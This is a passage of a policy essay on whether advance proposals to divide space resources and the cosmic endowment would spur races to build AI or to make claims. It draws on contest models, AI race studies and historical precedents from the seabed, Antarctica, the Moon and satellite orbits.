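If two rivals spend x and y dollars competing for a prize worth V dollars, and each receives a share proportional to its spending, an extra dollar from the first rival brings it V × y / (x + y)² dollars. When both spend the same amount, this equals V / (4x), so an extra dollar brings in more than a dollar until x reaches V/4. Each rival therefore spends a quarter of the prize's value and receives half of the prize, and together they spend half its value. Ten equal rivals would together spend nine-tenths of it.

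If a fixed rule gives each of the two rivals half, neither gains by spending. Each receives the same share as in the contest and keeps what it would have spent.

At $250 per galaxy, the lowest plausible price mentioned earlier, the 20 billion reachable galaxies would be worth $5 trillion, and two rivals would each spend $1.25 trillion on the race. If they thought the rule had a one-in-a-hundred chance of applying, they would each spend a hundredth as much, or $12.5 billion. So a speculative proposal that few people take seriously should cause little racing, while a draft treaty with real support could cause a lot. Governments also want wealth and weapons for other reasons, so much of the spending would happen anyway, and some of it, such as money for power stations, would produce something useful. The worst case is a party that gains strength by dropping safety precautions, because that endangers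 its rivals too.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies a race of this last kind. Teams share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores precautions moves faster. If it moves three times as fast as a careful rival, it takes three-quarters of the benefit. The careful team always gets something, but its share shrinks as the other team speeds up, so this guarantee does little to discourage recklessness. Inspections could help, because in the model a reckless team that gets caught loses its whole share to the careful one. With these numbers, and if lost speed is the only drawback of precautions, skipping them for a single round lowers a team's expected benefit once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three.

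The contest could continue in space. Forethought warns that if settlers may keep whatever they can grab and defend, they could end up "burning the cosmic commons", using up the energy of whole stars to launch more probes at slightly higher speeds. This might also favour settlers who care only about acquiring more. Forethought doesn't know how much this could waste, but it wants the guards on its proposed probes to enforce rules against racing.

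The AI Futures Project's Space Governance Plan warns that if people expect to divide the future according to bargaining power, they will spend the crucial years of AI development competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. One critic of the epilogue to *AI 2040* replied that it creates the same incentive, because the rich can buy up other people's claims.

The critic links this to online talk of escaping the "permanent underclass". People who believe that their wealth when AGI arrives will fix their place for ever have a reason to take wild risks, cut corners and fight any safety measure that might delay their payday. But the worry is older than *AI 2040*, and most people who joke about it seem more concerned about having no income on Earth than about missing out on other galaxies. Keeping quiet about galaxies wouldn't remove the worry. A believable promise that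 nobody will be left destitute might, and the dividend in *AI 2040* is such a promise.

The incentive would also be weaker if most people refused to sell their shares, since extra money would then buy little. A ban on sales would remove the incentive.

The epilogue's 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically also creates a contest, but one designed to reward useful effort. Even if people donate to hospitals in the hope of winning a galaxy, their money still funds hospitals. The critic expects people to game the scheme, and thinks that those who fear permanent poverty would rather get rich than do good and hope for a prize.

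A rule can reward strength without starting a race if it measures strength on a date that has already passed. Nobody can now increase the wealth they had in January 2020. Such a rule would be very unequal, but it would give no one a reason to hurry. A future date would, because everybody would know how long they had left to prepare.

Fixed rules also leave the parties something to fight over until they agree on one. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. It would get about 4 per cent of the galaxies under equal shares per person, half a per cent under equal shares per country, and 50 per cent under an even split with China. Its government therefore has good reason to want bargaining power when countries choose between these rules. A fixed rule removes the motive to gain power only once the parties expect to keep to it, so publishing three rival proposals could start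 a contest for power, even though adopting any one of them would end it.

### Equal shares and extra people

Even equal shares per person, which seem the clearest example of a fixed rule, would let anyone who can create persons increase their share. If the law counted digital people, a company that ran eight billion copies of its founder, as many as there are people alive today, would collect half the endowment. Other companies would have to make copies to keep up, and the rule would become a Tullock contest in which they spend computing power instead of money.

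Voting has the same weakness. *How to make the future better* points out that if digital beings had full political rights, their numbers would quickly give them almost all the votes. Whoever could create the most voters might then rewrite the original division, even if it had been fair.

The simplest defence is to close the list of owners on a date before copying becomes possible. This completely removes the incentive to make copies, but it also excludes everyone born later, including digital people who weren't created to gain shares. Counting all the clones of one person as a single owner, as the critic of the epilogue suggests, keeps the list open to other newcomers. The critic notes that people could still create children who are not clones but share all their parent's aims. The critic would treat forcing such aims on a child as a violation of the child's rights, though officials might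 find it hard to tell this apart from ordinary upbringing.

Another possibility is to take every new person's share out of their creator's. A founder with two and a half galaxies could then make as many copies as he liked, but they would divide those galaxies among them. This would protect the other owners and leave room for new people, but it would also make the descendants of large families poorer through no fault of their own.

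Releasing the endowment in stages makes the problem worse unless the same list of claimants applies at every stage. If a second tenth went to whoever was alive a century later, owners of the first tenth could spend it on creating claimants to the second.

### A result that doesn't depend on the winner

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky faced a similar problem, though it concerned the goals of the first superintelligence rather than property. If the programmers who finish first can give the AI their own goals, every group has a motive to fight over who those programmers will be. Yudkowsky wanted to remove that motive by having the AI act on humanity's considered wishes, whoever built it. A group that came second would then get the same future as if it had come first.

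In terms of Armstrong's model, a procedure that everyone trusted and accepted would reduce enmity to zero. Two teams that didn't mind who won would have no reason to cut safety to get ahead. A fixed division also reduces enmity, but by less, because it makes only one part of the result, the ownership of resources, independent of who wins.

Both ideas require each team to believe that its rivals would really run the fair procedure. A company that says it will serve all of humanity is hard to tell apart from one that intends to serve itself, and its rivals may race because they can't check. A fair procedure also won't satisfy people who expect to lose by it. A religious minority might suspect that humanity's considered wishes would leave no room for its way of life. It would then prefer a small chance of controlling the AI to the fair procedure, but might accept a guaranteed territory. A division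 has an advantage over Yudkowsky's procedure here, because people can accept it without trusting a prediction of what humanity would come to want.

### Talking about a race

The way advocates describe the problem could affect rivals before any agreement is reached. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the danger of an actual race from the danger of talking as if one were under way. Such talk can create a climate of fear in which people stop deliberating about what they want from AI, and it can persuade governments to start racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest describing AI as a project with shared benefits that countries can pursue together.

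The Cold War shows how much damage a mistaken belief about a race can do. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead, but the United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

Advocates' main argument for dividing the cosmic endowment early is that whoever leads in AI could take everything. This gives listeners who want to share a reason for a treaty, but it also gives those who want to win a reason for a bigger budget. President Trump drew the second conclusion from a similar claim in his proclamation on space, which, as Dinner reported, includes the sentence "The nation that leads in space will shape the future of humanity". Nothing suggests that essays about dividing galaxies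 inspired that sentence, but an official who already thinks this way could quote the opening pages of many such essays in support and leave out the rest.

Talk of a race could also make a division harder to discuss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders robust public debate about the risks. Governments that hide their capabilities from each other would also find it harder to agree on shares, since none could tell what the others were giving up.

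An advocate can reduce these dangers by stating the offer of shares along with the threat. Rivals who hear "The leader could take the asteroids" learn only about the prize. "Neither country could safely assume it will lead, and each would do well to guarantee the other a share" gives both sides a reason to slow down. This wording won't help with somebody who is certain of winning, but it would at least make the argument harder to reduce to a slogan about getting there first.

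No study has measured how proposals to divide the cosmic endowment affect racing. The available evidence comes from models, laboratory games and earlier scrambles for unclaimed territory. Researchers could get more direct evidence fairly cheaply by repeating the experiment on falling behind, this time guaranteeing the loser a payment. They could set the payment in advance for some pairs and make it depend on speed for others. They could tell a third group only that the prize had grown, which would directly test the critics' fear.

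## What happened when other unclaimed territories and resources were divided in advance?

Governments have tried to agree on who may use the seabed, Antarctica, the Moon and satellite orbits before most of them could reach these places. None of these is much like a galaxy, but we can compare what states claimed before and after someone proposed sharing. A jump in claims after the proposal would support the fear that talking about shares starts a race.

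### The sea

For about three centuries, most governments accepted that nobody owned the sea beyond a narrow strip along each coast, usually three nautical miles wide. Offshore oil gave them a reason to claim more. In 1942 Britain and Venezuela divided the seabed between Venezuela and Trinidad. Argentina issued a decree on its offshore minerals in January 1944, according to a list by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950).

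The most famous claim came on 28 September 1945, when President Truman proclaimed that the United States controlled the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from its coast. He said experts thought these resources were already usable or soon would be. Mexico issued a similar proclamation 31 days later. Chile and Peru followed in 1947 and several Arab states in 1949, according to a summary from the FAO, the UN's food agency.

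Countries adjusted the precedent to suit their own coasts. Truman had claimed the continental shelf but left the water above it open to everyone's ships. Chile and Peru would have gained little by copying him, because the shelf off western South America is very narrow. They instead claimed the sea itself out to a fixed distance from shore, and in 1952 they and Ecuador jointly declared zones 200 miles wide.

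A 1958 convention then made matters worse by giving each coastal state the seabed down to a depth of 200 metres, plus anything deeper that could be exploited. This was close to a bargaining-power rule, because better drilling equipment gave a country a stronger claim to more seabed. One Japanese law professor concluded that the whole ocean floor already belonged to coastal states.

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, tried to stop this in a speech on 1 November 1967. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) shows that he faced the same objection as people who want to discuss dividing galaxies today. He quoted an American congressman who called his proposal "premature" and asked, "why the rush?" Pardo answered that the scramble had already started. The United States was leasing tracts of seabed several hundred fathoms down, and the countries around the North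 Sea had divided its floor in 1964.

Pardo didn't want to divide the deep ocean floor between countries. He told poor coastal states that they would be deluding themselves if they expected to benefit from this, since rich countries would not leave valuable minerals alone just because they lay in the waters of a state too weak to mine them. He proposed instead that the deep seabed become the "common heritage of mankind", managed by a new international body for everyone's benefit, as Elisabeth Mann Borgese describes in her introduction to his collected speeches, *The Common Heritage* (Pardo 1975). Sztucki (1970) cites a list of five options that still included dividing the floor among coastal states.

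In December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that states and companies must not exploit the deep seabed until an international regime existed. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, but such resolutions don't bind states in the way a treaty does. A year later the Assembly adopted Pardo's principle in its *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970), but left the limits of the common area for later. The declaration therefore gave coastal states a reason to claim more seabed before the limits were set, since anything they claimed would come out of the common area.

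A conference to write a full treaty opened in December 1973. By the end of its 1974 session, it had drafted rules for 200-mile zones in which each coastal state would control the fish and minerals. The Canadian Museum of History's *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* calls this draft the "catalyst" for coastal states around the world to extend their claims. A later survey from the American Branch of the International Law Association counts 54 states with 200-mile economic zones by December 1983, and another 23 with 200-mile fishing zones. The treaty did not come into force until 1994.

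This is the best historical evidence that a proposal can speed up claims. However, governments already knew that coastal waters were valuable. Chile, Ecuador and Peru had claimed 200 miles since 1952, and Argentina and Panama had joined them before Pardo spoke. The United Nations (1998) describes growing worry by mid-century about pollution and about distant fishing fleets emptying coastal waters. At the 1974 session, about 100 countries spoke in favour of 200-mile zones. The draft mainly made governments more confident that others would tolerate a claim, and they had a reason to hurry because foreign trawlers were taking the fish.

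The same draft also gave states common limits for their claims. The Canadian Museum of History notes that two UN conferences, in 1958 and 1960, had failed to agree even on a 12-mile limit. After 1982, most countries settled on full sovereignty out to 12 miles and economic rights out to 200. Argentina and Brazil, which had claimed much more, reduced their claims in the early 1990s. So the proposal probably led states to make claims some years earlier and then limited those claims.

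Exclusive economic zones mostly follow a fixed rule, since their size depends on a country's coast and not on its wealth. The rule gives small islands a very large area of sea. A tiny island with a three-mile limit controls about 28 square nautical miles, but with a 200-mile limit it controls about 126,000, roughly 4,400 times as much. The Law of the Sea treaty therefore denies the wider zone to artificial islands and to rocks that cannot support people. Japan has still spent hundreds of millions of dollars protecting Okinotorishima, a reef whose dry parts are about the size of a couple of bedrooms. If ownership of a galaxy ever depends on population, somebody will put similar effort into influencing who counts as a person.

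Pardo's common heritage principle still applies to roughly half of the ocean floor, where the International Seabed Authority issues mining licences. To share sites, the 1982 treaty required a company to propose an area big enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal value. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for itself or for developing countries. Since the company didn't know which half it would keep, it had no reason to make one half worse.

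But the treaty also required companies to share their technology and limited how much they could mine, and the United States refused to sign. A 1994 agreement removed or weakened those terms, but the United States still hasn't joined. Pardo had quoted an estimate that the Pacific floor held enough copper for 6,000 years, and had suggested that large-scale mining might be possible within a decade, but by 2025 nobody had commercially mined the minerals the treaty covered. The common-heritage rule had lasted for decades partly because nobody would have profited from breaking it. In April 2025, with demand for battery metals rising, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law, without going through the Authority.

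### Antarctica

Between 1908 and the 1940s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Britain, New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina. Three of the claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later.

In 1948 the United States proposed that it and the seven claimants should govern Antarctica jointly. Most of them refused. Chile suggested freezing the dispute for some years instead, with no one giving up a claim. The Soviet government, which the American plan had left out, announced in 1950 that it would not recognise any settlement made without it. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party that was landing at Hope Bay. The American proposal did not calm the dispute between Britain, Argentina and Chile, but these events don't show that it caused the trouble, since the three had already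 been quarrelling for years.

Freezing territorial claims in Antarctica worked much better. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, after their scientists had spent 18 months cooperating there. Under Article IV, a country keeps whatever claim it had, other countries remain free to reject that claim, and nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force, such as building bases, can strengthen or weaken it. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The treaty also bans military bases and lets members inspect each other's stations.

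No country has made a new territorial claim in Antarctica since, but the old claims remain. In 2004 Australia sent a UN commission data about the seabed off its Antarctic territory and asked the commission not to consider it for the time being.

Members of the Antarctic Treaty spent six years negotiating rules for mining the continent and adopted a convention in 1988, but it failed after Australia and France turned against it the following year. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining altogether. The ban has no expiry date, although from 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it. Agreeing to leave the minerals in the ground was easier than agreeing on who should profit from them, and few companies wanted to drill through kilometres of ice anyway.

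### The Moon and other celestial bodies

Diplomats modelled the Outer Space Treaty on the Antarctic Treaty (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*). The Antarctic Treaty froze existing territorial claims, but no government had claimed any part of the Moon when the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, so it could ban claims of sovereignty altogether. The Outer Space Treaty now has 118 parties.

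The timing fits the insurance argument well. The United States and the Soviet Union were the only countries that launched spacecraft regularly, and neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first. On the day of the signing, a fire killed three American astronauts during a test on the launch pad. A ban on claiming the Moon protected each country in case it lost the race, and each gave up little because neither had a use for lunar land. When Americans landed in 1969, they planted a flag, and Congress passed a law stating that the flag was not a claim of ownership.

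The treaty didn't settle who owns material that somebody digs up. The 1979 Moon Agreement tried to fill this gap by applying Pardo's phrase to the Moon's resources and committing its members to set up an international regime once mining was about to become feasible. This commitment is the sort of conditional rule that MacAskill recommends, except that it has no measurable trigger.

The Moon Agreement came into force in 1984 with five members and has never had more than 18. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 and left in 2024. 80,000 Hours points out that none of the biggest space powers took part. The L5 Society, a group of American enthusiasts for settling space, campaigned against the agreement because they feared it would prevent private settlement. The United States never signed.

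The Moon Agreement did not make countries rush to claim the Moon, but it did provoke opposition. People who had no mines to protect organised against sharing the Moon's resources decades before anyone could extract them, and American officials came to avoid the phrase "common heritage". Publishing a scheme for dividing galaxies could similarly lead its opponents to organise first.

### Satellite orbits

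A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears still in the sky and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites that use the same frequencies need to stay apart. If they have to be two degrees apart, only 180 fit around the equator.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates these positions, traditionally on a first-come, first-served basis. This suited the few countries that had satellites. In response, a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, issued the Bogotá Declaration in December 1976. They claimed the part of the orbit above their own territory, and argued that the Outer Space Treaty did not apply because nobody had defined where outer space begins.

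Other governments rejected the claim, and satellite operators ignored it. No other countries rushed to claim pieces of orbit, probably because such a claim was useful only to countries on the equator and none of them could enforce it. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country. But the declaration may have helped poorer countries bargain for something more modest. In 1988 ITU members adopted a plan that reserved at least one orbital position, with certain frequencies, for every country.

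Reserved positions have often stood empty because many countries had no money for a satellite. The rest of the orbit stayed open to whoever filed first, so governments rushed to file claims. In the late 1980s Tonga, with a population of about 100,000, filed for 16 positions that it hoped to rent out. After protests it settled for six. By the 1990s governments were filing for many "paper satellites" that nobody had firm plans to build, since a filing cost little and could keep competitors away.

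The ITU responded by charging fees and asking for evidence of a real project. Since 2019 it has also required operators of large constellations to launch their satellites in stages or lose part of their claim. Even so, Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. The contrast between the two rules matches the models of racing, since filing early was an advantage for open positions but not for reserved ones.

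Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, was another successful sharing arrangement. It began in 1964 under agreements that everyone understood to be temporary. The United States had nearly all the technology, and its company Comsat started with about 61 per cent of the investment and managed the system. Forethought argues that the provisional terms helped persuade other countries to join, because they could bargain again once they knew more.

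They used that chance. Under the permanent agreements, which came into force in 1973, each member's share depended on its use of the network, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and Comsat gradually lost its role as manager. The stronger party gave up some control after a few years in which it could have become entrenched. It had a good reason to, since international calls required other countries to take part. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

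### The race in space now

National laws that let companies own what they extract in space have been filling the gap in the Outer Space Treaty. The United States passed the first in 2015, and Japan has since passed one too. The American law also states that the United States does not claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Belfer Center's *The New Space Race*, a 2026 explainer, reports that NASA arranged small purchases of lunar soil to build up a legal record, agreeing to pay one company $1.

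The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords in 2020, and more than 60 countries have now joined. The signatories accept that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. They also plan to use "safety zones", areas around a base or a machine where others should give notice and coordinate before they start work. These zones are supposed to be temporary and no larger than necessary, but nobody has agreed on a maximum size.

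Officials already see how a safety zone could become a claim. In 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. He warned in the directive that the first country to put one there could declare a "keep-out zone" and hinder American plans. Barentine and Venkatesan describe the same problem with the Outer Space Treaty. Because it requires countries to avoid interfering with each other's operations, whoever arrives first can take the best site and later arrivals have to work around it.

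The best sites are probably near the Moon's south pole, where there may be a lot of ice. According to the Belfer Center, NASA announced in March 2026 a $20 billion plan for a permanent outpost and aims to return to the Moon before China gets there. China wants its own base by the mid-2030s and is working with Russia to recruit partners. Thailand and Senegal have joined both the US-led group and the one led by China and Russia.

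Companies are competing for Earth orbits in which to run AI. Leicht (2026) describes projects at Google, SpaceX and Starcloud, a start-up that has raised $250 million and plans 88,000 satellites. The companies favour orbits 500 to 600 kilometres up that follow the line between day and night, where solar panels get constant sunlight and produce about four times as much energy as on the ground. SpaceX applied for a licence for a million satellites in January 2026. A few weeks earlier, Chinese applicants had filed with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites, though not specifically for data centres.

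A space race is under way for reasons unrelated to essays about galaxies. Leicht attributes the interest in orbital data centres to the demand for fast, reliable power and to local opposition to building on Earth. Officials who talk about the Moon mention China, ice and prestige.

Advocacy could still do harm by showing a government that wants ten square kilometres of the Moon that there is a much bigger prize. Some of the race may also exist only in filings. Starcloud still has to launch nearly all of its 88,000 satellites, and large filings have often come to nothing.

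### Few cases, and no runaway leader

The scramble for the sea began before Pardo's proposal, and the race to the Moon began before today's theorists made theirs. These proposals therefore can't have started either one, unless states were anticipating them. The 1974 draft may still have sped up claims that governments already had in mind.

The table compares the value of each resource when states adopted or drafted the rule with what happened to claims afterwards.

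| Rule | Immediate value | How it treated claims | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | High | Gave provisional shares | Members renegotiated them by 1973 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Low | Froze old claims and banned new ones | No new claims |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Low | Banned sovereignty | No claims except the Bogotá Declaration |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Low | Postponed rules on mining | Few members, and national laws from 2015 |
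| Draft 200-mile zones, 1974 | High | Gave permanent rights to coastal states | 77 states with 200-mile zones by the end of 1983 |
| Open satellite positions | High | Rewarded the first to file | Many speculative filings |

States tended to show restraint when a resource had little immediate value, when claims were frozen or forbidden, and when the terms were provisional. But Antarctica and the Moon had both low value and a ban on new claims, so we can't tell which of the two prevented conflict. Intelsat is the only case in the table where states shared a valuable resource without a rush, and its members also needed each other as customers. Low value doesn't protect a resource permanently. The deep seabed was worthless to miners for decades, and pressure on its rules grew once companies thought they could make money there.

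Six cases are also too few to rule out much. If every proposal to share had a one-in-three chance of setting off a scramble, the cases in the first four rows would still all turn out calm about a fifth of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the cases as independent when the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty copied from the Antarctic one.

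It is also easy to leave out the cases that went badly. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide the lands that Europeans had not yet reached. They mostly avoided fighting each other over the Americas, but France, England and the Netherlands had no share and ignored the treaty, and the people who lived there had no say. An agreement between the two leading powers can leave the rest of the world with nothing. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, European governments agreed on conditions for new claims on the African coast, including that the claimant should establish some authority there. A rule that rewards occupation gives every government a reason to occupy. European governments had already begun seizing territory before the conference, but they took most of the continent in the three decades after it.

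None of these cases involved a party that could outgrow all the others combined, as the leader in AI might. The United States in 1945 came closest, with perhaps half the world's manufacturing and, for a few years, the only atomic bombs. It claimed its own continental shelf but left the water above it open, partly because its navy and merchant ships depended on free passage near other countries' coasts and would have suffered if everyone had copied a bolder claim. Intelsat's American managers likewise needed foreign telephone companies. A country whose robots could build whatever it wanted from asteroids might need neither foreign ports nor foreign customers, so these precedents give little reason to expect it to hold back.
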